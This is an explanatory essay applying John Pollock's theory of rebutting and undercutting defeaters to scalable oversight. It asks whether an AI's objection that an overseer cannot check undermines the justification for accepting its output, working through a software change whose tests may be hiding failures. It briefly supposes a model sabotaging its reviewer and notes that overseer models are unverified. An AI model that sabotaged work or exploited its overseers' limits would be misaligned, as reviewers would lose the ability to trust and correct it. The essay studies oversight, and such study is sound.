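# Whether an AI output's justification depends on the overseer's reasoning ability

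## Justification, defeaters and the limited overseer

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for a weaker overseer to evaluate or train a more capable AI system. The overseer is the person, team, or other model people already trust that decides whether to accept or reward an output. The methods exist because a capable model can write a proof or software that its overseer could not have written, and the overseer may be unable to tell whether it is good by inspecting it.

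*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of scalable oversight that are in use. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of aligning the training of AI models with only limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More reviewers could relieve the shortage of labour described in the 2016 definition, but may not help with the shortage of ability described in the 2022 definition if they are no more able than the existing ones. Most of the methods are still being researched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, though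 that depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from human judgements of its outputs, as a current approach, and laboratories have used it for years.

Suppose a model gives good reasons for an output but also identifies an objection to it that no human overseer can check. Does the objection weaken the output's justification? One view bases justification on ideal reasons, which are the reasons that would remain after all relevant reasoning, regardless of who can follow it. On this view, the overseer's limits affect only whether she can tell that the output is justified. A rival view bases justification on bounded reasons, which are those a given reasoner can find, follow and weigh within her limits. On this view, an objection the overseer is unable to assess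 may have no bearing on what she is justified in accepting.

Philosophers had a vocabulary for this dispute before language models existed. Much of it comes from the American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009). Prakken and Horty recount in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that he set out to formalise everyday reasoning and then implemented the result in an automated reasoner called OSCAR.

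### What an overseer decides

An overseer who accepts an output is acting as well as forming an opinion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two settings for this. In training, her verdicts contribute to a signal that shapes the model. At deployment, she is often one person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. In both settings she can err by accepting too much or too little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the aim as appropriate reliance, meaning that the overseer intervenes on erroneous outputs and trusts the system where it works well. An overseer who rejects whatever she cannot verify herself will approve few bad outputs, but she will also lose most of the benefit of consulting the model.

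Her decision involves the truth of a claim, the justification for it and her own confidence in it, and these do not always go together. For example, Fermat's last theorem was true all along, but Pollock (2010), in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, points out that its truth alone did not justify anyone in believing it before Andrew Wiles found his proof. He concludes that how well justified a belief is depends on the arguments the believer has constructed so far, not on its content.

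Pollock uses the example against the view that degrees of justification behave like probabilities. The probability calculus gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so on that view mathematicians would have been completely justified in believing the theorem without any argument for it. The objection matters for oversight because the standard form of such an account treats everyone as already justified in believing every logical truth, so it cannot represent an overseer who is still working some of them out.

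An overseer's confidence is a psychological state, and she can have it without justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a man who sees his wife in a romantic embrace with a neighbour but rationalises it and goes on believing that she is faithful. He is still confident, but his belief is no longer justified. An overseer could as easily make the opposite mistake and feel uneasy about an output that her evidence supports well. Pollock holds that a belief is justified outright only when its support exceeds some threshold, and that context sets the threshold where logic alone cannot. A change to a hospital's dosing software presumably needs more support than a change to the colour of a button.

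### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Most reasons outside mathematics are defeasible, meaning they support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and more information can take that support away. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the support a reason gives a conclusion. Pollock distinguished two kinds in 1970.

Pollock (1994) illustrates defeaters with an example about colour in *Justification and Defeat*. If an object looks red, that is a reason to believe that it is red. Suppose the observer then learns that red lights are shining on the object and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. She should stop inferring that the object is red, but nothing she has learned suggests that it is some other colour, since red objects also look red under red light. She has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that the evidence does not support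 the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. If a trustworthy friend had instead told her that the object was white, she would have had a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion false.

Rebuttal is symmetrical. If the friend's testimony counts against the object's being red, then the object's looking red counts equally against the testimony, and further evidence is needed to settle what color it is. Undercutting is not symmetrical, because evidence about the lamps can weaken the support that the object's red appearance gives, but that appearance is no evidence about the lamps.

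Philosophers also disagree about what defeaters are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take them to be facts outside the believer's perspective. On this view, the fact that a blue light is shining on some widgets prevents a person from knowing that they are blue, even if they are, but does not make her unjustified in believing it. Others take defeaters to be the believer's own mental states, such as her belief that the light is on, and these do undermine her justification. An objection that only the model has fits neither view neatly, because it is outside the overseer's perspective but inside the model's. Some philosophers also recognise normative defeaters, which are doubts or evidence that someone lacks but ought to have.

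### Inference graphs

A reasoner rarely has just one argument and one objection. To keep track of many at once, Pollock drew them as an inference graph. Each node is a step of reasoning, with starting information at the edges and conclusions further in. An inference link runs between a conclusion and whatever the reasoner inferred it from, and a defeat link runs between a defeater and its target. The graph holds everything the reasoner has argued for, including conclusions that she should not believe. Which of them she should believe depends on their status, and Pollock begins with three rules for working it out:

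1. A node is undefeated if no defeat link reaches it or any of the nodes from which it descends.
2. A node is undefeated if the nodes it was immediately inferred from are all undefeated and every node that defeats it is itself defeated.
3. A node is defeated if one of the nodes it was immediately inferred from is defeated, or if some undefeated node defeats it.

The rules are recursive. One starts with the nodes that nothing attacks, which rule 1 settles, and works outwards. In Pollock's example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, a person has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that they are not. Then Simon, whom he regards as very reliable, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Nothing attacks Simon's remark, so it is undefeated. It undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony, and since a defeated defeater has no effect, the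 original generalisation is undefeated again.

The rules cannot assign a status to arguments that attack each other in a circle. Suppose Jones says that it is raining, Smith says that it is not, and the two are equally reliable. Neither conclusion can receive a status until the other has one. Pollock thought it obvious that one should withhold belief, and his earlier treatment gave such conclusions a further status, provisional defeat. A provisionally defeated conclusion is not fit to believe but can still prevent other conclusions from being justified. In 1994 he judged that treatment inadequate and replaced it with a more general test, which Koons (2025) sets out in *John Pollock's System*. Under this test, a node counts as undefeated only if it is marked undefeated in every labelling of the graph that follows the rules and labels as many nodes as possible.

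An objection too weak to cancel a conclusion can still lower the support for it. Pollock imagines a forecaster who is right 90% of the time and predicts rain, and a man who is right 80% of the time and predicts dry weather from the state of his bunion. He thinks one might still be weakly justified in expecting rain, but not if the man were right 89% of the time.

Pollock kept revising his treatment of circles until the end of his life, and critics have asked what standard guided the revisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Wolfgang Spohn complained that Pollock could appeal only to intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to particular cases. This is a fair objection to the theory as a general account of rationality, but it is weaker for graphs without circles. Pollock observes that all the standard theories agree with the three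 rules in simple cases, and the most important case below is simple.

### Justified and warranted

For Pollock, a conclusion is justified for a reasoner if it is undefeated in the graph of all the reasoning she has done so far. It is warranted, or has what he calls "justification in the limit", if it is undefeated in an idealised graph of all the reasoning that could be done from her current information.

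A reasoner can lose a justified belief by gathering more information or by thinking longer about information she already had, since further thought may turn up a defeater. Pollock calls this second possibility diachronic defeasibility. It makes his framework well suited to oversight, where two parties may hold the same documents but one may have thought about them further than the other.

Pollock argues mathematically that, in general, no reasoner can produce all the warranted conclusions and no others. If a reasoner infers a claim P defeasibly, P is warranted only if its negation is not a theorem of logic, since a proof of the negation would defeat it. But it follows from a theorem of Alonzo Church that no mechanical procedure can list all the formulas that are not theorems of the predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some". So a reasoner who waits for confirmation that nothing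 defeats P may wait for ever, and one who does not wait will sometimes affirm conclusions that are justified at that stage but not warranted. Only reasoners confined to very weak languages avoid this problem. Since people and machines cannot wait for an endless process to finish before they act, Pollock concludes that they must act on their justified beliefs.

Warrant is also relative to the reasoner, because the idealised graph grows from the information that a particular reasoner has. Someone with different information may be warranted in different conclusions. Warrant does not guarantee truth either, since perfect reasoning from a misleading record leads to a conclusion that is warranted but false.

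### A software change that passes its tests

An overseer must decide whether to approve a software change that a model has written. She and the model have the same record: the log of Wednesday's test run, a copy of the test code from Monday, and the project's edit history. The log shows that all tests passed. That is a defeasible reason to believe the change is safe, because an unsafe change would normally make some test fail.

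The overseer stops there, but the model goes on to read the test code. It notices that a shared fixture, set-up code that many tests rely on, catches errors and lets the tests pass anyway. The log could therefore have been clean even if the change was unsafe. This gives the model an undercutting defeater for the step from "all tests pass" to "this change is safe", although it has found no bug and the change may be good.

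The edit history also shows that someone deleted the fixture on Tuesday, the day before the run. The entry lists the file under a new name, so recognizing it as the fixture takes some tracing, which neither the overseer nor the model has done.

The deletion defeats the model's defeater. The model saw the fixture in Monday's code and inferred that it was still there on Wednesday. Pollock calls this kind of step temporal projection, in which the fact that something was true earlier is a defeasible reason to believe that it is still true. Evidence that it stopped being true in between, such as the fixture's removal on Tuesday, undercuts the step. Similarly, if a neighbour painted his white house blue yesterday, having seen it white before that is no longer a reason to expect it to be white tomorrow.

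The three graphs start from the same record and differ only in the inferences drawn from it.

| Conclusion | Overseer's graph | Model's graph | Completed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixture was gone before the run | not drawn | not drawn | undefeated |
| The fixture hid failures, so passing does not show safety | not drawn | undefeated | defeated |
| This change is safe | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |

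In the overseer's graph, nothing attacks the claim of safety, so it is undefeated by rule 1. The model's graph contains an objection that nothing attacks, and this objection defeats the claim by rule 3. In the completed graph, nothing attacks the deletion, and it defeats the objection. The claim is then undefeated by rule 2, because the log entry that supports it is undefeated and the claim's only defeater is defeated. The claim is therefore justified for the overseer, unjustified for the model, and warranted.

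The model was right that the fixture hid failures on Monday, and the deletion gives no reason to doubt that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about the widgets. Someone who discovers the blue light, then carries a widget out of its range and sees that it is still blue, can keep believing in the light but no longer has to doubt the widget's color because of it. Epistemologists call a consideration like the model's a misleading defeater, and their stock example has the same structure. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother testifies that he was abroad that day and that his identical twin was in the library. Anyone who heard only this should doubt the witness. But the mother is a compulsive liar, there is no twin, and Tom took the book.

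The model reasoned more than the overseer and ended further from the completed graph, so the abler reasoner's verdict is not necessarily the ideal one. The overseer deserves no credit for this, because if nobody had deleted the fixture, the model would have been right and she would have been approving a change on worthless evidence. The problem is structural. Defeaters can form a chain in which one consideration defeats the claim, another defeats that one, and so on. Under Pollock's rules, the claim is then undefeated when the number of defeaters in view is even and defeated when it is odd. Each further step reverses the verdict, so a reasoner who has taken three steps out of four is no closer to the right answer than one who has taken a single step.

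Real cases may seldom form such tidy chains, and a reasoner who looks further may well be right more often than one who does not. But this would be an empirical fact about a particular model and kind of task, and the theory of defeat does not guarantee it. Nothing in the model's own graph shows whether the graph is complete, either. The one in the table is complete only because the example stipulates it. If the edit history also showed that the test server was still running a stored copy of Monday's code, the claim of safety would be defeated again.

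Disclosure can have the uncomfortable effect of removing an overseer's justification for a claim that was warranted all along. Suppose the model tells her about the fixture and she confirms from Monday's code that it hides failures. Her graph now matches the model's, but she has lost her justification for the claim by learning something true.

Engineers who write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, treat defeaters more strictly than Pollock does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) follows a method called Assurance 2.0, under which a claim counts as unsupported once someone raises a potential defeater. The claim, along with every claim that rests on it, stays unsupported until the team has either refuted the defeater or sustained it and amended the case. In Pollock's graph, a possible defeater has no effect until someone has an argument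 for it, but under Assurance 2.0, asking whether some fixture might be hiding failures is enough to suspend approval. This strictness is sensible where approving an unsafe system would be very harmful, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who can raise questions that take a long time to answer. Neither rule addresses objections that never reach the overseer.

### Three ways to be out of reach

The overseer missed the fixture because she did not read the test code, and with a little more effort she would have found it. Effort alone is not enough to find some other defeaters.

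The overseer may be unable to find the defeater. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work. If the fixture sits in one file among forty thousand and the model submits a change every few minutes, no reviewer will find it in time. But she would understand the problem at once if someone showed it to her, and she could confirm it by opening the file, so an honest report from the model removes the obstacle.

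The reviewer may be unable to understand the objection. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* mentions this limit too, as work that falls outside the reviewer's expertise. Suppose the tests are uninformative because the change can fail only when two processors write to memory in an unusual order, and understanding the explanation takes training she does not have. A report then helps her much less, because she can repeat the objection but cannot say what would count for or against it. She can still treat it as testimony, as the swan-watcher did with Herbert. Her reason to believe the objection is then that the model reported it and is reliable about such things, and anything that casts doubt on the model's reliability undercuts that reason.

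The overseer may also understand a defeater but have no way to check it. She can easily understand the claim "The fixture hid a failure in Wednesday's run", but if the machine that ran the tests no longer exists and nobody saved its state, she can neither establish the claim nor dismiss it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* raises the more extreme possibility that very powerful systems could carry out polynomial-time computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of polynomial length. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A model could state the result of such a computation in one sentence, but the record a person would need to verify it would be too long for anyone to read.

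An uncheckable defeater is one that the model has and the overseer can neither confirm nor refute. If a defeater was merely hard to find, the model can make it checkable by pointing it out, but this does not help an overseer who lacks the expertise or means to check it. The overseer can be unable to check the answer to a defeater for the same reasons. She might be able to confirm that the fixture hides failures but not be able to follow the evidence that it was gone by Wednesday. Everything she can check would then count against a change that is warranted.

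Time, training and better tools all move these limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and having capable systems debate one another, among the common themes of the field. It also notes that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that serve as overseers. If an overseer asks a second model to check the model's objection, she adds a node to her graph, "the checker reports that the objection fails". The checker must be reliable for that node to support the conclusion that the objection fails, and a defeater for its reliability may be just as hard for her to find, understand or check as the original objection.

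## Which defeaters count against a limited reasoner

In the software example, one change received three verdicts because the overseer's graph, the model's graph and the completed graph contained different defeaters. The verdict that matters depends on which defeaters count against the overseer. A defeater might count if it would survive all relevant reasoning, if the overseer already has it, if she ought to have had it, or if an ordinary person could reach it. Epistemologists have argued over these standards mostly using cases about doctors, witnesses and people who ignore their colleagues. They also tend to use "justified" more broadly than Pollock did, to cover whatever a belief needs before a person may hold it.

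### Everything that completed reasoning would turn up

The strictest standard counts every defeater that would remain after all the relevant reasoning was done, even if no human could do it. If a fixture was hiding failures when the tests ran, the clean log is worthless as evidence, even if the reviewer stopped reading early. Under this standard, two people with the same record also get the same verdict, even if one reasons better than the other, which seems right if the question is what the record supports.

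In *Epistemology*, a set of written answers about his field, Pollock says that much work on rationality assumes only ideal agents, with unlimited memory and reasoning power, can be truly rational. On this view, real people can at best come close.

The completed-reasoning standard is weaker than one that counts every damaging fact. Madison, in *On Social Defeat*, retells a case from Gilbert Harman in which Tom reads a true newspaper story about the assassination of a civil-rights leader. Everyone else in the room has since heard eyewitnesses falsely deny the story to prevent unrest, and no longer knows what to believe. Harman held that Tom doesn't know that the assassination happened either. The fact that eyewitnesses have denied the story is a factual defeater, meaning a truth that would have removed Tom's justification if he had come to believe it. Madison is inclined to say that such a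 reader does know, because he was lucky only in which evidence reached him. Whether or not Tom knows, he could not discover the denials by reasoning from his own information, so they do not count against him under the completed-reasoning standard.

### What the reasoner already has

A more modest standard counts only the defeaters a reasoner has. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, base their version on Pollock's two kinds of defeater. On their account, a person has a defeater of either kind if she has available a good way of forming beliefs that would probably produce it from her current mental states. This goes a little further than Pollock's test, which considers only the reasoning she has done so far, because it includes easy steps she has not yet taken.

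Graham and Lyons include the restriction to a person's own mental states because they do not want an unopened encyclopedia on a nearby shelf to support her believing everything printed in it. The same argument applies to defeaters. If an unread file could take away a reviewer's justification for approving a change, an unread file should also be able to supply it, but nobody thinks a reviewer may approve a change because of a favourable report she has not opened.

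Graham and Lyons also deny that a groundless doubt can defeat justification. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey had held that it can, since a person who believes something while doubting the source of her belief has incoherent attitudes. Graham and Lyons reply that incoherence shows only that she should give up one of the attitudes, and that the groundless doubt is the better one to give up. An overseer with a baseless hunch that the model is sabotaging her should therefore give up the hunch and keep her well-supported belief that the change is safe.

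A reasoner can possess a defeater to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose Chuck believes he has never owned a weapon, but his parents gave him Chinese throwing stars for a birthday in the 1980s. Graham and Lyons say his justification is greatly reduced if he would remember them after three seconds' thought, but only slightly reduced if he would remember them only after concentrating for a long time and watching a few ninja films.

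They point out in a footnote that this changes what happens in long chains of defeaters. A defeater of a defeater is usually harder to think of than the original, and a defeater of that one is harder still, so later links tend to matter less and less. Under Pollock's rules, each new link fully reverses the verdict. Giving later links less weight makes verdicts more stable, but the weight depends on how hard a consideration is to find, not on whether it is correct. In the software example, the renamed file that recorded the fixture's deletion would have counted for little because it was obscure, even though it gave the right answer.

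The main complaint against this standard is that it excuses people for not listening. Mona Simion describes Bill, a scientist so convinced that women are not worth hearing on scientific matters that his attention wanders whenever one speaks. His colleague Mary gives him conclusive evidence that his experiment was seriously flawed, and he takes in none of it. According to Simion in *Defeat*, Graham and Lyons have to say that Bill's belief in his result is still justified, because Mary's evidence never became one of his mental states. They might answer that he did hear her voice and that a good listener could have recovered her point from the sound, but that answer would not cover evidence in an unopened file.

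### What the reasoner ought to have had

Normative defeaters are supposed to cover such cases, but writers use the term in two senses. Lackey's normative defeaters are propositions that a person ought to believe given evidence she already has. In Lackey's example, an otherwise reliable optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost useless. Alice rejects the diagnosis for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. Lackey says that Alice has a defeater for her belief that the accident happened, because she ought to believe that her vision is unreliable.

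Graham and Lyons agree that Alice's belief is defeated, but they think the duty to believe is not needed to explain why, since the optometrist's report is already part of her evidence and directly weakens her justification. They also give a case where the duty would require the wrong response. Edwina phones David, who is indoors, to say that it is raining. Then Fiona, whom he has equal reason to trust, phones to say that it is not. David should stop believing that it is raining and suspend judgement, but Lackey's account would oblige him to believe that it is not raining.

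The other use of the term covers evidence that a person lacks and should have had. This is the use that matters for an overseer who skips a file. Its leading defender, Sanford Goldberg, holds in *Should have known* (2017) that a person should have known something if she does not know it, other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about her knowledge, and she could meet those expectations only by knowing it. He argues that all three conditions can hold even when her evidence leaves her in no position to know. In one of his examples, which Madison reports, a daycare worker who has lost a child on an outing should know where the child is, although she now has no way of knowing.

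Madison also quotes a case from Hilary Kornblith that resembles oversight. Jones, a headstrong young physicist, presents a paper, and a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. Jones wants praise and pays so little attention that he does not hear the objection. Kornblith judges that Jones's continued belief in his paper is unjustified. A reviewer who turns off a model's warnings before approving its work is in a similar position, and it would be strange if turning them off made her approval better justified.

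Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, examines the principle by which Goldberg works out the damage. A belief can be no more justified than the person's actual evidence, E, makes it. It can also be no more justified than it would have been if she had acquired the evidence she should have had, N, and updated on it rationally. If probabilities measure justification, the level of justification for a claim p can be no higher than the smaller of two numbers:

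min { Pr(p | E), Pr(p | E and N) }

Suppose a clean test log makes it 90% probable that a change is safe, but the test code the overseer should have read would lower this to 40%. Goldberg's principle then limits her justification to 40%, even though she hasn't read the code.

Benton finds this counterintuitive, because opening the file makes no difference to her justification, which has already fallen to 40%. Learning something that counts against her belief ought to lower her justification. Goldberg could say that unread evidence lowers justification partway and reading it lowers justification further, but he would then need to explain the size of each drop. He could also refuse to treat justification as a probability. The calculation would then not apply, but the size of the penalty would still be unexplained.

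Benton doubts that expectations alone can create obligations. Professor X has always returned her referee reports within a week, so people who know this reasonably expect the next one within a week, but she breaks no rule if it takes her two. Likewise, if a reviewer usually spends an hour on the test code, her team will come to expect it, but their expectation alone doesn't show that she owes it to them. Expectations can also be bad. Simion imagines a society whose members have practical reasons for a custom of not trusting women or Black people, and points out that a member who follows the custom is still in the wrong epistemically.

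Other critics reject normative defeat altogether. In *Against normative defeat* (2021), Nikolaj Nottelmann argues that normative defeat, if it were real, would be more bizarre than people generally recognise. He thinks the supposed cases are better described as lucky or undeserved justification. On this view, a reviewer who skipped the test code would still have a justified belief, but the justification would be lucky or undeserved. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends evidentialism, the view that justification depends on the evidence a person has, against Goldberg's argument. It argues that the verdicts that make his view attractive can be reached in a better way.

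In *Normative Expectations in Epistemology*, Goldberg argues that explaining such expectations away has more drawbacks than many philosophers appreciate, because they are so common. He prefers normative defeat to the alternatives but does not claim to have vindicated it. For oversight, the view's main weakness is that it depends on a prior account of what people may expect of an overseer. Nobody has a settled account of that for work that no reviewer fully understands.

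### What a human being could know

Simion's own standard looks to human abilities first and brings in social roles later. Simion (2024), in *Resistance to Evidence and Epistemic Proper Function*, holds that a fact d defeats the support that evidence e gives a claim p if the person is in a position to know d and

P(p | e and d) < P(p | e)

where P is probability on her total evidence. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters both satisfy the inequality. Because the test asks only whether the probability falls, it covers partial defeat as well.

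On this account, a person is in a position to know a fact if she has a knowledge-producing capacity that, for knowers of her type, could easily take the fact in. Simion describes three kinds of limit on this. First, some facts are of the wrong kind for a given knower. A car in the driveway is evidence to Simion that its owner is home, but not to her three-year-old son, who cannot yet make the connection. Second, there may be too many facts, since nobody can process everything in her field of vision. Third, the surroundings matter, because people can be expected to read the newspaper on the table but not a letter under the doormat.

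She refers to types of knower to answer a puzzle about duties to believe. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty they cannot fulfil. But people mostly cannot choose their beliefs, which suggests that they have no duty to believe anything. If the principle applied to each person individually, it would also excuse Bill, whose bias leaves him unable to believe what women tell him about science.

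One response is to drop the principle for belief. Richard Feldman compared the duty to follow one's evidence to the duties of teachers and parents, who have those duties even if they are too incompetent to carry them out. Simion thinks this makes the duty too weak, since being a mafia boss also comes with duties. She keeps the principle but applies it to the type of thinker rather than the individual. Bill ought to take in Mary's evidence because people with his cognitive architecture can, and his bias is only part of what Simion calls his "cognitive furniture". On her view, nobody is obliged to know every truth of arithmetic, because no human could.

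Simion also argues that evidence creates duties to believe as well as permissions. She reasons that people must not ignore defeaters, so defeaters impose duties. Good evidence can outweigh a defeater, and a mere permission could not outweigh a duty, so good evidence must impose duties too. Graham and Lyons disagree and hold that reasons typically only permit belief. If Simion is right, an overseer who has no defeater but refuses to believe that a well-supported output is correct makes the same kind of epistemic mistake as one who ignores a warning.

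Simion distinguishes being in a position to know something from being in a position to come to know it, which narrows the range of facts that people are in a position to know. She is in a position to know that there is a computer in front of her, but only in a position to come to know what is happening in the next room, since she would have to go and look. She therefore needs a further principle for the case of a doctor who has stopped reading the research and so still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers. She proposes that keeping up with the field is part of functioning properly as a doctor, so the research he missed defeats his belief. It does not defeat the same belief in Gerry, a patient who learned it from his own doctor years ago.

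Simion concedes that she owes an account of how to sort knowers into types, but she thinks the problem is mild. It may be more serious for an overseer. The reviewer's lack of training in how processors share memory is not part of their cognitive architecture, because a course could fix it. It also differs from a bias, because the reviewer cannot fix it before Friday's release by being more open-minded.

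### Three flaws in one software change

The standards give conflicting results for the same change, depending on which flaw the overseer considers. In each case below, the tests have passed, the defeater is correct, and nothing defeats it.

In one case, a fixture was hiding failures when the tests ran, and the overseer would discover this if she spent an hour reading the test code. In another, the tests could not have triggered the rare memory fault described earlier. She would never find the fault alone, but a team of specialists with analysis tools would find it within a month. In the last case, the model has derived that some attack on the program's encryption will succeed. No human could follow the derivation, which takes billions of steps and has no shorter version. Nobody can confirm the result by trying the attack either, because the derivation does not specify the attack.

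| Which defeaters count | An hour's reading | A team with tools | No human could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that survive completed reasoning | counts | counts | counts |
| Those she possesses | does not count while the file is unread | does not count | does not count |
| Those she ought to have had | counts if her job includes reading test code | counts if her job includes calling in the team | does not count, unless people may expect the impossible |
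| Those within human reach | counts, but only through her role | counts, if at all, through her role | does not count |

Under Simion's standard, the overseer is only in a position to come to know about the fixture, because she has to open a file to learn about it, even though the reading takes just an hour. The standard therefore has to rely on her role as a reviewer, which makes it work much like Goldberg's. Unlike Goldberg, Simion derives the role's demands from the reviewer's function of producing knowledge, so a company could not cancel them by telling its reviewers not to bother with test code.

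Goldberg's standard has trouble with the derivation that nobody can follow. The program's users may feel entitled to expect that whoever approves its encryption knows it is secure. If that expectation is legitimate, the reviewer should have known about the attack, just as the daycare worker should have known where the child was. Goldberg can avoid this result by saying that an expectation is legitimate only if some human could meet it, but he would then be accepting a version of "ought implies can" that looks much like Simion's.

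Neither author says much about tools and teams. Pollock comes closer when he explains what a theory of human reasoning should describe. His example is the Wason selection task, in which four cards show a red face, a black face, a nine and a ten. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a red face has an even number on the other side. Most choose the red card and the ten, but they should choose the red card and the nine, because a red face on the other side of the nine would refute the claim. Almost everyone gets this wrong at first but easily sees the answer once someone explains it.

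Pollock concludes that a theory of competence should describe how people would reason if they had adequate time to deliberate, often with considerable help from peers who point out their errors. He was describing the norms of reasoning, but the idea also applies to which defeaters count against a belief. The overseer would recognise the fixture as a problem as soon as a colleague showed it to her, and the memory fault once someone had explained it patiently enough. The billion-step derivation has no explanation that she could follow. One advantage of counting only the defeaters she could recognise once they were explained is that the standard does not depend on the size of her team.

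### Whether weaker overseers get better-justified outputs

Suppose a company replaces an experienced reviewer with a trainee, and both have read the same clean log and test code. The experienced reviewer would quickly realise that the fixture hides failures, but the trainee would not realise it even with much more time. If only possessed defeaters count, the change is unjustified under the experienced reviewer but justified under the trainee, so the company could raise its proportion of justified approvals by hiring people who notice less.

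Simion uses an argument of this kind against Alvin Goldman's theory of defeat. Goldman held that a person's belief is defeated if she could also have used another reliable way of forming beliefs, and using it would have led her not to hold the belief. Simion describes a racist professor who looks only at his white students, doesn't notice the Black students raising their hands, and so believes that the Black students are inactive in class. If he is also so dogmatic that seeing the hands would not have changed his mind, then on Goldman's account the defeater is gone, and the professor's dogmatism has improved the standing of his belief.

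Simion's standard avoids this result when the overseers are all human, because the abilities of the species set the bar for everyone, but not when the overseers are of different kinds. Information that Max cannot process is neither evidence nor a defeater for him. If a company replaced its human reviewers with a small trusted model, the natural extension of the theory to machines would imply that anything such a model cannot process no longer counts as evidence or as a defeater.

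Advocates of bounded reasons can partly answer this objection by pointing out that limits remove supporting reasons as well as defeaters, so a weak overseer's outputs are not always better justified. A toddler who has no defeater for the claim that a bridge is safe also has no grounds for it. The objection therefore applies only where the grounds are easier to grasp than the flaw. The software change is still such a case, because anyone can read "all tests passed", while finding the problem may take an expert.

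A bolder reply accepts the result and denies that it is absurd. Simion already accepts a similar result, that Gerry's belief about ulcers is justified and the negligent doctor's is not. This seems harmless because nobody would let Gerry prescribe treatment. A standard of justification can determine what a particular overseer may believe without determining who should be the overseer, and a company could choose its reviewers by how often the changes they approve turn out to work. This reply weakens the objection considerably, but anyone who gives it must concede that telling an outsider an overseer was justified in approving an output tells her little about the output unless she knows how able the overseer was.

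### Whether anyone could know an output's status

If every surviving defeater counts, no one may be able to tell whether an output is justified. The overseer would need to know that nothing in the completed reasoning defeats it, and failing to find a defeater is poor evidence of that when her search covers a tiny part of the possibilities. Pollock's result that no reasoner can produce all the warranted conclusions and no others also rules out a general procedure for sorting claims into those that would survive and those that would not. For example, to know that a program will never reach some bad state, one has to rule out every run that would reach it, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no single method can do this for all programs.

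These results still allow some claims to be settled. Mathematicians can settle a theorem by proving it, and engineers can check some small programs completely. Many hard claims are impractical to settle even when no mathematical limit prevents it, because a search that would eventually end may take longer than anyone has.

Pollock had a more basic objection to theorising about ideal agents. People come to philosophy wondering what they should believe and do, and he took these to be questions about ourselves, "with all of our cognitive limitations". An ideal agent should perhaps believe all the logical consequences of her beliefs, but Pollock thought real people have no such obligation because they cannot do it. Bayesians, who analyse rational belief in terms of probabilities, replied that they were interested only in ideal agents. Pollock answered that they therefore had little to tell us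 about epistemology.

Pollock's argument shows that "believe whatever would survive completed reasoning" is useless as an instruction. The argument is weaker against someone who uses completed reasoning as a standard for judging beliefs. "Believe only what is true" is not much use as an instruction either, but a false belief is still a mistake, however well the believer reasoned. Pollock allows that one can define rationality by reference to ideal agents, and says only that this was never what interested him.

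Simion doubts that there is a straightforward way to get from the ideal to advice for real people. Whenever an ideal agent knows something, she might also know that she knows it, and it is unclear what follows for someone who can hardly come close to this. Advising real reasoners to get as near to the ideal as they can may mislead them, because the chain of defeaters in the software example shows that an extra step of good reasoning can take a person from the right verdict to the wrong one.

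Pollock's example of Fermat's last theorem is also awkward for the completed-reasoning standard. No defeater of a provable theorem survives completed reasoning, so by this standard, someone who believed the theorem in 1900 because he liked how it looked held a belief with the same status as Wiles's. A defender can answer that the theorem had full support all along, but this person didn't base his belief on that support. Epistemologists routinely distinguish having such support (propositional justification) from basing a belief on it (doxastic justification). However, a defender who relies on this distinction no longer gives a single verdict.

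### Two questions and one decision

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. One is how strongly the reasons support the output, and every defeater that is not itself defeated matters to that question. The other is whether this overseer is reasonable to accept the output, which depends only on defeaters she has, should have had or could discover.

Pollock gives some support to this division. He thought philosophers had often confused at least two concepts of justification. One is roughly whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. The other, which he called an "essentially first person concept", concerns how a person should direct her own thinking. *Against normative defeat* separates the standing of a belief from the credit due to the believer. Nottelmann draws the line differently, though, since his careless inquirer has a justified belief that she does not deserve. Some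 epistemologists also say that a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a scientist, is blameless but unjustified in believing that there is a tree in front of it.

The division removes most of the disagreement about the encryption flaw that no human could follow. Advocates of ideal reasons and of bounded reasons can agree that an overseer who has heard nothing about the derivation can reasonably accept a change even though its support is in fact defeated.

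Separating the question of support from the question of reasonableness helps much less with the fixture that an hour's reading would have revealed. Everyone can agree that the test log does not support the change. But Graham and Lyons would say that an overseer who left the file unread has no defeater, while Goldberg and Simion would say that she has one if reading it was part of her job. The three bounded standards now give rival answers to the question of reasonableness, and separating the two questions does not show which answer is right.

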